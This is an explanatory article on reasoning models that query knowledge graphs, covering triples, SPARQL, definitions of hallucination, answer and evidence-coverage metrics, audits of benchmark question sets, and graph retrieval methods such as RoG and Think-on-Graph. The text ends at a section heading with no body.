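# Reasoning models that search knowledge graphs, and how reliable they are against hallucination

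## Knowledge graphs, searching reasoning models and hallucination

A knowledge graph is a store of facts in which named relations link entities such as people, places, films or drugs. A large language model also holds many facts, but they are stored in numerical weights learned in training, where they are hard to look up or correct. Researchers have therefore built systems in which a model can query a graph while it works on a question. The newest of these use reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer and can send a query at any point. The aim is to reduce invented facts and give answers that a reader can trace to an entry in the graph. Neither is guaranteed, because a model can search the wrong part of the graph, or retrieve the right facts and still answer from model memory, meaning what it retains from training.

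### Triples, hops and formal queries

The unit of a knowledge graph is the triple: an entity, a relation and a second entity. Sun, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Search-on-Graph-R1*, write the whole graph as a set of them,

$$G = \{(e, r, e') \mid e, e' \in E,\; r \in R\},$$

where $E$ is the set of entities and $R$ the set of relations. Each triple runs in one direction, from $e$ to $e'$. Take the question "In which country was the director of Parasite born?", which concerns the 2019 South Korean film, and a graph that holds four triples:

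- (Parasite, directed by, Bong Joon-ho)
- (Bong Joon-ho, place of birth, Daegu)
- (Daegu, country, South Korea)
- (Parasite, country of origin, South Korea)

The answer lies at the end of a path through the first three:

$$\text{Parasite} \xrightarrow{\text{directed by}} \text{Bong Joon-ho} \xrightarrow{\text{place of birth}} \text{Daegu} \xrightarrow{\text{country}} \text{South Korea}$$

Each step along a relation is a hop, so this question takes three hops. The country-of-origin triple is a one-hop shortcut. It is true and leads to the right answer, but where a film comes from doesn't determine where its director was born. If Bong had been born in Osaka, the three-hop path would lead to Japan, but the shortcut would still lead to South Korea. Someone who sees only the final answer cannot tell which path the model took.

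In knowledge graph question answering, a system is given a question and a graph and must return the set of entities that answer the question. Test sets tend to make this a little easier than it is in practice. Sun and colleagues, following earlier work, assume that a previous step has matched the word "Parasite" to the right node (the film, not the organism), and they start the search from that node.

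The classical way to get the answer is a formal query. SPARQL is the query language that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains for graphs of this kind. The current standard dates from 2013, and W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026) is a working draft of its successor. A query consists mainly of triple patterns, which are triples in which a variable, written with a question mark, may stand in for any element. With the names simplified, the Parasite question becomes:

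```
SELECT ?country
WHERE {
  :Parasite   :directedBy     ?director .
  ?director   :placeOfBirth   ?city .
  ?city       :country        ?country .
}
```

SELECT names the variable to return, and WHERE lists the pattern to match. The database looks for every way of filling in the variables that makes all three lines match triples in the graph. Here there is one, and it gives South Korea as the answer. Each line is a hop, so the query also records the route to the answer. Sun and colleagues use this route when they build training data.

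The match is exact, and every solution must fill every variable in the pattern. If the triple that places Daegu in South Korea is deleted, the query returns nothing, although two of its three lines still match. A query with the relation name `:birthplace` would also return nothing if the relation is named `:placeOfBirth` in the graph, so whoever writes the query has to know the graph's vocabulary.

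Most studies use one of two general-purpose graphs, Freebase or Wikidata. Google shut down Freebase, the older of the two, in 2016, but research groups still run copies on their own servers because several standard question sets (WebQSP, ComplexWebQuestions, GrailQA) draw their answers from it. Other question sets, such as QALD-10, use Wikidata, which volunteers edit and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts.

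The choice of graph affects what a result means. Freebase often records a fact with several participants, such as an actor's performance in a film, through an extra unnamed node. Sun and colleagues walk through a ComplexWebQuestions question about the capital of the state whose major export is apple trees. The path runs from Apple Tree to an unnamed node, then to Washington and then to Olympia, so what a person would count as two steps takes three hops. Wikidata keeps changing, so a score on it applies to a particular snapshot. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's volunteers, reported on a split of the graph in January 2026 that moved out the records of scholarly articles, about a third of all items.

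### What a reasoning model gains from retrieval

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward), to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. *Search-o1* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness of these models. A long chain needs many facts, and one missing fact can make every later step wrong. Its example is a chemistry problem about the number of carbon atoms in the product of a three-step reaction. A model that does not know the structure of one compound, trans-cinnamaldehyde, has to assume one, and the remaining steps depend on that assumption.

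They also counted hedging words in the output of QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, on a set of hard science questions. "Perhaps" appeared more than 30 times per answer on average. The count is a rough measure of missing knowledge, since a model may hedge about its logic as well as its facts, but the chemistry case shows the mechanism fairly clearly.

Retrieval means fetching information from an outside source while the model is answering. According to *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025), retrieval can fill gaps in a model's knowledge, correct errors in its memory, and let an operator update knowledge without retraining. It also lets a reader trace an answer to its source. In theory, graphs suit these purposes well, because an editor can change a single triple and a reader can inspect one.

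The simplest form, standard retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), retrieves once and then writes. If that search covers only triples about the film, it is not enough for the Parasite question. It returns the director's name and the country of origin but nothing on Daegu, which is connected to Bong and not to Parasite. The system needs the director's name from the first query to write the second. *Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs* (Poudel, Chapagain and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of a searching reasoning model on this dependence. At least one decision about evidence (whether to search, what to search for, when to stop) must depend on the reasoning or the evidence so far. The system must also draw on an external source and use what it finds in later steps. A pipeline that retrieves several times on a fixed schedule does not qualify.

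In Search-on-Graph-R1, the model's input begins with the question and the starting entity. At each turn, the model writes either a search call or a final answer. A separate program runs each search call against the graph and appends the resulting triples, as text, to the input for the next turn. The run ends when the model writes a final answer. If it uses up its allotted turns first, the run ends with an empty answer.

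A good run on the Parasite graph would take four turns: one query for the director, one for Bong's place of birth, one for Daegu's country, and then the answer. A model in this loop is called a graph agent, and the full record of a run, including its reasoning, queries, triples and answer, is called a trajectory. Unless the model restricts its first query to the "directed by" relation, the triples returned for Parasite include the film's country of origin as well as the director's name, and the model could mistake that country for the answer and stop there.

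### From formal queries to trained graph agents

Early systems that joined language models to graphs had the model translate a question into a formal query. The model had to choose the graph's relation names before seeing what the graph contained, and it could not revise them afterward. In *Think-on-Graph*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) instead prompted a model, without extra training, to search the graph one hop at a time. In their opening example, a question about Australia's majority party, the formal query fails because the graph has no "majority party" relation for the country. The model that searches hop by hop finds the triple (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese) and supplies Albanese's party from its own memory.

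Search by reasoning models developed separately and began with text. In January 2025, Li and colleagues' Search-o1 prompted a reasoning model to pause while reasoning, search for documents and continue with a condensed version of the results. Two months later, *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to search text, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Graph counterparts, which are small models by 2026 standards, followed from late 2025. KG-R1 (*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) has 3 billion parameters and was trained to query a graph over several turns. Search-on-Graph-R1, from July 2026, has 8 billion.

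### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has shifted, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. In summarization research, it meant any passage that the source document did not support, even a factually correct one. In much of the later work, it came to mean a fluent statement that is false about the world. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls the first kind faithfulness hallucinations and the second factuality hallucinations.

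The sources used to judge an answer can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that reply a hallucination, while a researcher on open question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose stating, before measuring anything, which reference determines what is true and which source takes precedence when they conflict.

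A graph agent's output can be checked against the facts themselves and against the triples it retrieved. In this setting, a hallucination is a statement in the output that contradicts either of these or is supported by neither. *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, which counts a response as hallucinated if any statement in it is inconsistent with the objective facts or with the retrieved part of the graph.

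An answer can be false, contradict the retrieved triples, or be true but unsupported by them. Small changes to the Parasite example produce each of these three cases.

| Triples retrieved | Answer given | True? | Relation to the triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full three-hop path | Japan | No | Contradicts them |
| The same path, but with an erroneous last triple (Daegu, country, Japan) | Japan | No | Follows from them |
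| The same path with the erroneous triple | South Korea | Yes | Contradicts them |
| Only (Parasite, directed by, Bong Joon-ho) | South Korea | Yes | No support |
| Only (Parasite, country of origin, South Korea) | South Korea | Yes | No support |

A false answer often contradicts the evidence too, but not when it repeats an error in the graph. If the graph lists Daegu as a city in Japan, a model that follows the graph will answer incorrectly, and it can only give the true answer by contradicting its evidence.

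A model can also contradict the graph when the graph is right and the needed triples are in the model's input. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the question is which business conference the company PLS Inc sponsors. The retrieved triples identify MarketMakers as a business conference sponsored by PLS Inc. The model answered "Dealmakers Expo", another event the company sponsors, on the grounds that it sounded business-focused. Zhu and colleagues hand-labelled the responses of three systems that feed graph facts to a language model, on two Freebase question sets and one Wikidata set, and found hallucinations in 29.65% of responses on average.

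A true but unsupported answer is hard to classify. It is not a hallucination under the definition above, because the facts support it, and it also passes Zhu and colleagues' test. If the retrieved triples are the only reference, Liu and colleagues' framework would label the claim "unknown" rather than false. However, the survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts something very similar as "procedural hallucination", in which every statement is correct but the model reached it by flawed reasoning or without a proper basis in its training data. For a graph agent, the relevant basis is what it retrieved. The last two rows of the table also differ in cause. A model that has only the director's name must fill the gap from memory, while one that has only the country of origin may instead draw an invalid inference from a true triple.

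An answer without support in the retrieved triples matters little for a casual question about a film, but it matters to someone who has to check the answer before acting on it, such as a doctor or lawyer. If the model answers "South Korea" and the trajectory contains a triple naming Bong Joon-ho but nothing about his birth, the user must look the fact up from scratch. The trajectory would look the same if the model had misremembered and answered "Japan". Correcting the graph also may not correct an answer that came from the model's memory.

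A system could be required to support each claim with evidence, revise it or withhold it, which Poudel and colleagues call hard grounding. They note that such a system answers fewer questions when retrieval fails. In the Australian example, a strict rule would have blocked a correct answer, because the party membership came from memory. None of the 13 searching systems in their main comparison imposes such a rule, though nearly all of them search text rather than graphs. The usual scoring does not impose one either, because it compares only the final answer with a reference answer, and so would count all three "South Korea" rows in the table as successes.

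## How reliability is measured

To score an agent's search as well as its final answer, researchers need a list of the triples each question requires, which the older question sets don't include. Auditors also judged only about half of the sampled reference answers in the two most popular of these sets to be correct.

### Scoring the answer

Exact match is the strictest rule for comparing two answers. It requires the two strings to be identical after a program removes superficial differences. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) converts both strings to lower case and strips articles, punctuation and extra spaces. "south korea." then matches "South Korea", but "Republic of Korea" does not.

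Many questions have several right answers, so a metric also needs a rule for sets. Hit@1 takes the system's top answer $\hat{y}_i$ to question $i$ and counts it as right if it matches any member of the reference set $Y_i^*$. Over $M$ questions,

$$\text{Hit@1} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i \in Y_i^*\right],$$

where the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A looser variant, often written "Hits", gives credit if a right answer appears anywhere in the output, so a system that lists ten guesses gets ten chances.

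F1 penalizes both missing and surplus answers. If $P$ (precision) is the share of the system's answers that are right, and $R$ (recall) is the share of the reference answers that it found, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The same answer can score very differently on Hit@1 and F1. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks for "the book" by Charles Darwin and has 94 distinct reference answers. A system that names only *The Origin of Species* gets full marks on Hit@1 and an F1 of about 0.02.

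F1 also has two versions. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of graphs with missing facts, compares whole answers. *Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which trains graph agents to retrieve supporting triples, compares individual words. If the reference is "South Korea" and the system answers "North Korea", the whole-answer F1 is 0 but the word-level F1 is 0.5, because one of the two words matches.

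### Scoring the search

Sun, Zhao and colleagues distinguish correct, reached and supported answers. An answer is correct if it matches the reference. It is reached if the reference answer was among the entities the graph returned at any point in the run. It is supported if the retrieved triples are enough to derive it, meaning the question's formal query would return the answer from a graph containing only those triples.

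Comparing a model's accuracy with the share of questions on which the graph returned the correct answer, which is easy to compute, gives a rough check on where its answers come from. Plan-on-Graph, an agent that prompts GPT-4o-mini to search a graph, answered 39.33% of questions correctly on GTSQA, a Wikidata question set. The graph returned the correct answer on 35.70% of questions. So on at least 3.63% of the questions, or 9.2% of those the agent got right, the correct answer never appeared in a query result. The true share could be much larger, because the agent may have answered some questions wrongly even though the graph returned the correct answer.

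For each question, Sun and Kazakov check whether the answer is an exact match and whether it contains, word for word, an entity that the graph returned. Their correct-via-tool rate is the share of all questions that meet both conditions. Their most accurate 7-billion-parameter agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, got 40.0% of the ComplexWebQuestions test set right, but only 5.8% right via the tool. They gave the agent a deliberately bare interface to Freebase, so the gap may be smaller in other systems.

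Neither measure takes account of the steps before the answer. Evidence coverage does. If $S^*$ is the set of triples that a question needs and $T(\tau)$ is the set of all triples retrieved in trajectory $\tau$, then

$$\text{Cov}(\tau) = \frac{|T(\tau) \cap S^*|}{|S^*|}.$$

A triple that the model recalls but never retrieves adds nothing to the score. A system's score is the average over all questions. Sun, Zhao and colleagues also use coverage as a training reward.

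The remaining measure is the human-annotated hallucination rate, which is the share of responses in which human readers find at least one hallucinated statement. Zhu and colleagues reported an average rate of 29.65%. This measure of hallucination is the most direct, but it is expensive because people have to read every response and check it against the facts and the retrieved triples.

Four runs on the Parasite question show how these measures differ. Every run ends with the answer "South Korea". The three needed triples are those on the path through Bong Joon-ho and Daegu.

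| Run | Exact match, Hit@1, F1 | Graph returned the answer | Correct via tool | Evidence coverage | Supported | Hallucinated statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only, no queries | 1 | No | No | 0/3 | No | No |
| Country-of-origin triple only | 1 | Yes | Yes | 0/3 | No | No |
| "Directed by" triple only | 1 | No | No | 1/3 | No | No |
| All three needed triples | 1 | Yes | Yes | 3/3 | Yes | No |

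All four runs get full marks on the answer metrics. They also pass human annotation, provided that everything else in each response is true. If the memory-only run had added that Bong was born in Seoul, an annotator should mark that claim as false. The shortcut run passes both tests that look for the answer in the query results, because the country-of-origin triple contains "South Korea". Only coverage and the test for support reveal the shortcut.

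Coverage also has weaknesses. If the one needed triple retrieved in the third row had been (Daegu, country, South Korea), coverage would still be one third, even though the graph would have returned the answer. Full coverage doesn't prove that the model used the triples, since it could retrieve all three and still answer from memory. An agent can also raise its coverage by retrieving as many triples as possible, so researchers need to report precision too, the share of retrieved triples that the question needed.

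The score also depends on which triples are listed. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) gives two examples. One question asks for the country of the administrative region that includes Nieuw-Weerdinge. The listed path runs through Emmen to the Netherlands, but Wikidata also links Nieuw-Weerdinge directly to the Netherlands, and that triple answers the question equally well. The other question asks for the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild. Gregory and the grandchild are both saints, so a single triple about Gregory gives the right answer for the wrong person. In both cases, an agent that retrieves only the single triple scores zero coverage. It also fails the test for support, because the formal query runs through the region or the grandchild and finds no match in that triple.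 Yet only the second answer rests on bad reasoning. Full coverage guarantees a supported answer, but a low score on either measure doesn't prove that the reasoning was unsound.

### The standard question sets and their faults

Five question sets recur in this field. WebQSP builds on an earlier collection of questions, which researchers gathered from Google's search suggestions and crowd workers answered using Freebase, and adds a formal query for each question. Most of its questions are simple. Cattaneo and colleagues found that 34.5% of the test questions need more than one hop and none need more than two. To create ComplexWebQuestions, researchers used a program to add conditions, comparisons and superlatives to WebQSP's queries, and crowd workers then rephrased the resulting machine-written questions.

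GrailQA, also built on Freebase, tests generalization. Some of its test questions combine relations from the training questions in new ways, and others use relations that don't appear in training. MetaQA contains one-, two- and three-hop questions about a graph of films. QALD-10 has 394 test questions that experts wrote for Wikidata, and only 387 for training.

Zhang and colleagues hand-checked more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 question sets, including four of these five. Two annotators reviewed each pair independently and settled disagreements by discussion. On average, they judged 57% of the pairs in a set correct.

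| Question set | Graph | Pairs checked | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | Freebase | 100 | 52% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | Freebase | 300 | 49.3% |
| GrailQA | Freebase | 60 | 30% |
| MetaQA | Film graph | 60 | 20% |

The audit did not cover QALD-10. Its predecessors QALD-9 and QALD-9-Plus scored 62% and 63%, also from samples of 60. For MetaQA, the paper's table gives 20% but its text gives 25%. Samples of 60 give only rough figures, and the 95% confidence interval for GrailQA runs from about 20% to 43%. Still, sampling error is too small to explain the low scores of the two most popular sets. The interval for ComplexWebQuestions, which had the largest sample, is about 44% to 55%.

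Some reference answers are wrong. In WebQSP, the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis is "2005". Others are incomplete. One GrailQA question asks for a fossil from the Eocene, but its reference answer lists only one species. Some questions make no sense. One in ComplexWebQuestions asks for the time zone of the place where the time zone is Central Western, and its reference answers are forms of government.

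Outdated answers in a benchmark can favor agents that rely on the graph. WebQSP gives Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. The auditors count this as an error, and for a user it is one. But an agent that searches an old copy of Freebase will find Humala and be marked correct, even though the answer is false today, while a model that answers from more recent memory will be marked wrong. The MetaQA figure probably has the same problem. The auditors' printed example of a MetaQA error is a list of release dates that leaves out a film from 2023, which a film graph from 2018 could not contain.

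These faults make high scores hard to interpret. Sun, Zhao and colleagues list a Hit@1 of 85.7% on WebQSP for Reasoning on Graphs (RoG), which was trained on WebQSP's training questions. If only 52% of the pairs are sound, RoG must have matched a reference that the auditors would fault on roughly a third of all the questions. Some of those matches are harmless, because naming one item from an incomplete list is still correct. In other cases, RoG has probably learned the annotators' habits or accurately reported outdated facts from the graph.

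### Question sets that come with their evidence

Zhang and colleagues built a replacement, KGQAGen-10k, with 10,787 questions on Wikidata. Their program starts from an entity with an important Wikipedia article and collects a small sample of neighbouring triples. GPT-4.1 then checks whether these can support a question of at least two hops, and if not, it selects the entities to expand next. Once there are enough triples, GPT-4.1 writes a question, the answers, the supporting triples and a formal query. The program runs the query on Wikidata and compares the results with the listed answers. If they differ, GPT-4o-mini tries up to three times to repair the query, and the program discards questions that still fail.

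In a hand check of 300 questions, 289 (96.3%) were correct. The query check missed the errors in the other 11. One question is which architect of Costa Rica's national stadium also won several general elections, and its listed answer is Ricardo Jiménez Oreamuno, a politician who was not an architect. The query ran and returned this answer, but the query and the question had different meanings.

Cattaneo and colleagues are more critical of the set. They found that 9.4% of its test questions contain their own answer, whereas the original audit classed only 2 of its 300 questions that way. They also note that GPT-4o failed on 10.38% of the test questions even with the supporting triples in its input.

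Their own set, GTSQA, has 30,477 training questions and 1,622 test questions. GPT-4.1 wrote these too, from small samples of Wikidata, and a program checked them against a snapshot from July 2025. The main difference is that every test question needs all of its starting entities, and the supporting triples form a tree with no loops, so an agent can't skip part of the tree and still satisfy every condition. Their example of a question that fails this requirement asks about an instrument played by both Francis Lickerish and Yehonatan Geffen's child. Wikidata lists only the guitar for Lickerish, so an agent could ignore Geffen.

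The final filter kept a question only if GPT-4o-mini answered it correctly twice when given the supporting triples. Of 1,630 candidates, 8 failed. Two human annotators then rated each of 150 questions. Both found at most minor fluency problems in 92.0% of them, and they never both raised a serious objection to the same question on the same criterion.

Because the supporting triples are known, the metrics can be compared directly. In the results below, GPT-5-mini wrote every final answer, and the systems differ in how they chose the triples it was given. Think-on-Graph searches hop by hop, RoG predicts paths of relations, and SubgraphRAG scores all the triples in a large neighbourhood at once and keeps the 200 highest-scoring ones.

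| System | Correct (Hits) | Graph returned the answer | Evidence coverage | Precision of triples | Triples retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 31.4% | – | – | – | – |
| Think-on-Graph | 53.0% | 36.1% | 32.8% | 7.0% | 8 |
| RoG | 67.5% | 72.9% | 54.7% | 24.0% | 72 |
| SubgraphRAG | 78.2% | 85.3% | 79.1% | 1.3% | 200 |

Think-on-Graph answered 53.0% of the questions correctly but retrieved the answer for only 36.1%, so at least 31% of its correct answers were not in the triples it passed on. SubgraphRAG, by contrast, retrieved most of the evidence along with a great deal of irrelevant material. GPT-5-mini handled the irrelevant material well, though smaller models benefit less from such large retrievals. Each system ran at its own default settings, so the results aren't directly comparable. Across the systems tested, Cattaneo and colleagues found that coverage predicted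 accuracy much better than whether the answer had been retrieved, which is a good reason to report coverage.

Before such sets existed, researchers who needed supporting triples often used the shortest paths between the starting entities and the answer. For four-hop questions in GTSQA, only 13% of the triples on those paths belong to the real evidence, and the paths omit more than 72% of that evidence. Measuring coverage against shortest paths would therefore reward models for taking the shortcuts that the measure is meant to detect.

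GTSQA has limits too. It supplies the starting entities and has no questions that require counting, filtering or negation. Because GPT-4o-mini had to solve every test question from its triples, the set tests retrieval much more than reasoning over what an agent has retrieved.

### How much the model already knew

A model may score high on an older question set without much help from the graph. On Mintaka, a set of human-written questions that researchers use with Wikidata, Cattaneo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini scored 79.1% without retrieval. Adding triples from RoG raised this to 79.7%, and triples from SubgraphRAG raised it to 85.8%. On GTSQA, SubgraphRAG raised the same model's score from 31.4% to 78.2%. The useful measure is the difference between a model's scores with and without retrieval, and there is little room for improvement when the model has already learned the question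 set in training.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, call this problem contamination, meaning overlap between test questions and training data. They gave three open models questions from March 2024 about films and sport, without retrieval. On the film questions, Qwen2-72B, whose training data end in June 2023, scored 24.4%. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model with data up to mid-2024, scored 43.9%. Newer models are also better in general, so this comparison doesn't isolate contamination. On sport questions about fast-changing facts, scores rose from 3.8% to 27.4%. This is stronger evidence, because better reasoning can't produce the result of a match that the model has never read about.

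HybridRAG-Bench limits the overlap between its questions and the tested models' training data by using research preprints that appeared after that data ends. A language model extracts a graph of entities and relations from the preprints. A program then samples paths through the graph, and a language model turns each path and the matching passages of text into a question and an answer. The published version has 2,869 questions on reinforcement learning, technology policy and bioinformatics. Because the graph comes from texts, the benchmark tests GraphRAG and text search, not the use of a curated graph such as Wikidata.

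The results suggest that retrieval can help a lot when memory is less useful, but that the method matters. On the reinforcement learning questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 37.8% with no retrieval and 43.7% with ordinary text search. Pasting in the triples directly connected to the question's main entities lowered the score to 27.6%. The best system, EvoReasoner, which searches both graph and text over several steps, scored 75.7%. EvoReasoner comes from the same earlier work as the tool that built the graph, which may have given it some advantage.

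Even with contamination control, the four models answered between 23% and 44% of questions correctly without retrieval across the three subjects. The score depends heavily on the type of question. On the reinforcement learning set, Qwen2.5-72B without retrieval answered 16% of the ordinary multi-hop questions correctly but 68% of the counterfactual ones, which ask what would change if some detail of a paper were different. A cautious, sensible guess is often marked correct on counterfactual questions. Even the 16% may not come from memory, because new papers reuse old methods and datasets, so a model trained on earlier work can guess some of the answers.

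This protection is also temporary. Models trained after the preprints appeared may have them in their training data, so each new generation of models needs new questions. Lin and colleagues automated the whole process for that reason.

### Strict matching, lenient matching and model judges

Exact match rejects many correct answers. For example, one WebQSP question is what the Australian dollar is called, and the reference answer is "AUD", so "Australian dollar" is marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o-mini to check whether answers that failed exact match meant the same as the reference. This raised GPT-4o's measured accuracy on KGQAGen-10k from 45.3% to 54.2%. When the input included the supporting triples, the gain was smaller, from 82.5% to 84.9%, perhaps because GPT-4o could copy names from the triples in the same form as the reference.

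Lenient matching rarely changes which system scores higher, but LLaMA2-7B trailed LLaMA-3.1-8B under exact match (6.9% against 8.9%) and led it under lenient matching (12.3% against 11.9%). Lenient matching also lowers GPT-4o's failure rate on KGQAGen-10k's test questions, when given the evidence, from 10.38% to 7.8%. In tests with triples removed, Wang and colleagues found that the choice of matching rule slightly changed the size of the losses but not which kind of missing evidence caused the largest loss.

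A simpler lenient rule is containment, which accepts any output that includes the reference answer as a substring. Sun and Kazakov report both exact match and containment for an agent whose performance collapsed late in training. Within 50 training steps, exact match fell from 39.5% to zero, while containment fell from 46.1% to 12.1%, so about one output in eight still contained the right answer. But containment can be too lenient. If the reference answer is "South Korea", it would accept "either North Korea or South Korea", and even "not South Korea but Japan".

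A language model can catch cases like these, but its mistakes are harder to predict. In the two-step scheme, the model judges only answers that failed exact match. It can mark them correct but can't reject answers that already passed, so any mistake that changes the score raises it. When the same kind of model also writes or filters the questions, as in HybridRAG-Bench, a misreading at one stage can go unnoticed at the next.

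Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested the reliability of the language model they used as a judge. They needed supporting triples for a question set that had none, so a program listed candidate paths and the model decided which ones supported the question. A path could end at a plausible answer without supporting the question. For a question about the prime minister of Pakistan in 1999, the judge had to reject a path that linked candidates to the office but did not include the year. Three graduate students checked 200 of the decisions without seeing the model's verdicts, and their judgments matched the model's on 93.0%. That is good agreement for a difficult task, but the remaining errors affect coverage scores on that set, where the two best agents are less than four points apart.

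## How a model retrieves from a knowledge graph

Retrieval systems for knowledge graphs differ mainly in how much of the graph the language model receives before it chooses a path. Some select a set of triples or paths in one pass and give it to the model, which then writes the answer. Others give the model a few relations at a time, and it selects which to follow. In graph-constrained decoding, the model writes a path while a program blocks every word that would produce a path that isn't in the graph. All of these systems start from an entity named in the question, so an error in identifying that entity affects every later step.

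### Finding the starting entity

Entity linking means matching a name in the question to a node in the graph. A typical linker looks up nodes with similar names and uses the rest of the question to choose among them. For "In which country was the director of Parasite born?", the candidates include the 2019 Korean film, the organism and an American horror film from 1982. The word "director" rules out the organism, but choosing the Korean film over the American one requires knowing which film people usually mean. If the linker picks the 1982 film, the search goes from its director, Charles Band, to his birthplace, Los Angeles, and then to the United States. Every triple on that path is true and the answer follows from them, so someone checking the evidence would have to notice that it concerns the wrong film.

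Most experiments skip entity linking. Cattaneo and colleagues left it out of GTSQA because they regard it as a separate research problem. Shrestha and Kim (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, use MetaQA, whose questions mark the entity with brackets, and look for an exactly matching name. The starting node supplied with a question can also make a test too easy. Cattaneo and colleagues note that KGQAGen-10k gives only the node from which each question's triples were sampled. The question may not mention that node, and the node often reveals the answer.

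Published scores usually leave out entity-linking errors that a user would encounter. *KG2Code* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 2 of 50 wrong answers to entity linking, but its system had already received a small piece of the graph around the right entities, which makes linking easier than matching a name against all of Wikidata.

### Retrieval in one pass

Reasoning on Graphs (RoG) has a language model write a plan before any search takes place. The model reads the question and writes several sequences of relations, which for the Parasite question might be:

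- directed by → place of birth → country
- country of origin

A program starts at Parasite, follows each sequence through the graph and returns the complete paths as text. The language model then answers from those paths. In this case, it would receive both the three-hop path and the shortcut.

The model plans without seeing which relations the entities have, so its plan may not match the graph. If the graph links Daegu to a province and the province to South Korea, the plan above fails at the last step. RoG reduces such failures by fine-tuning its planner on questions about the same graph, with the shortest paths to the answer as training targets. On the Parasite graph, the shortest path is the country-of-origin triple, so this training would teach the planner to take the shortcut. Cattaneo and colleagues found that retrievers learned better from the triples needed to answer a question than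 from shortest paths.

Instead of making a plan, SubgraphRAG uses a small neural network to score every triple near the starting entity. The score depends on the wording of the question and the triple, and on the triple's position relative to the starting entity. Position matters because the neighbourhood may contain hundreds of triples that place some city in some country, and only Daegu's is relevant. The system passes the highest-scoring triples to a language model. Because it scores each triple separately, it might keep Bong's place of birth and the film's country of origin but drop the triple that places Daegu in South Korea. The language model would then have to supply the missing fact from memory or take the shortcut. Keeping more triples reduces this risk but brings in more irrelevant ones.

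GNN-RAG instead scores entities with a graph neural network, which passes numerical signals along the relations so that each entity's score depends on the entities and relations around it. The highest-scoring entities become candidate answers, and the system gives the language model the shortest paths from the starting entity to each candidate. Suppose the network correctly ranks South Korea first. The shortest path from Parasite to South Korea is again the country-of-origin triple. The network may have used Bong's birthplace to find the answer, but the language model and the reader get only that triple.

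In the ComplexWebQuestions results reported in *STEM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), RoG does better on one-hop questions and GNN-RAG does better on questions of three or more hops. RoG's F1 falls from 62.9 on one-hop questions to 37.8 on those of three or more hops, while GNN-RAG scores 47.4 on one-hop questions, 69.4 on two-hop and 51.8 on longer ones. Both used Llama 2 models of about 7 billion parameters. A written plan fails if any one of its relations is wrong, which probably explains much of RoG's decline on long paths.

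### Searching step by step

Think-on-Graph has the model choose each hop from the relations it is shown, and keeps several partial paths at once, a method called beam search. With a beam of three, the search for Parasite would go roughly as follows.

1. **Expand.** A program lists the relations attached to Parasite, such as "directed by", "country of origin", "cast member" and "composer".
2. **Prune.** The model scores the relations and keeps at most three. The program fetches the entities at the other end, and the model prunes those too.
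3. **Check.** The model decides whether the paths so far are sufficient to answer the question. If they are not, the next round expands from Bong Joon-ho and the other surviving entities.

The second round should find Daegu, and the third should find South Korea. If the search reaches its depth limit before the model rates the evidence as sufficient, the model answers from what it learned in training.

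Because the model is given the real relation names, it cannot plan a route that doesn't exist. But a relation pruned in one round, such as "directed by", cannot be recovered in a later one. The check can also fail, since a model that has learned that Bong is South Korean may judge his name sufficient after one hop. It may also accept the film's country of origin as the answer. In tests by Sun, Zhao and colleagues using GPT-4o-mini, Think-on-Graph retrieved only 37.3% of the needed triples on GTSQA.

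Plan-on-Graph tries to let the model recover from wrong turns. The model first splits the question into sub-goals, which here are to find the director, the director's birthplace and the country of that place. As it searches, it records the paths it has explored and the sub-goals it has met. When the evidence is insufficient, it reviews this record and decides whether to continue or return to an earlier entity. If it had followed "country of origin" to South Korea, the review could show that the director's birthplace was still missing, and the model could return to Parasite and try "directed by".

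Plan-on-Graph relies on the same model that made a mistake to correct it. On GTSQA with GPT-4o-mini, it retrieved 25.4% of the needed triples, fewer than Think-on-Graph, and was also less accurate. On WikiWebQuestions, which moves WebQSP's questions to Wikidata, it retrieved slightly more than Think-on-Graph (69.9% against 68.8%). These results give little sign that self-correction by a prompted model helps it retrieve more complete evidence.

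### Allowing only paths that exist

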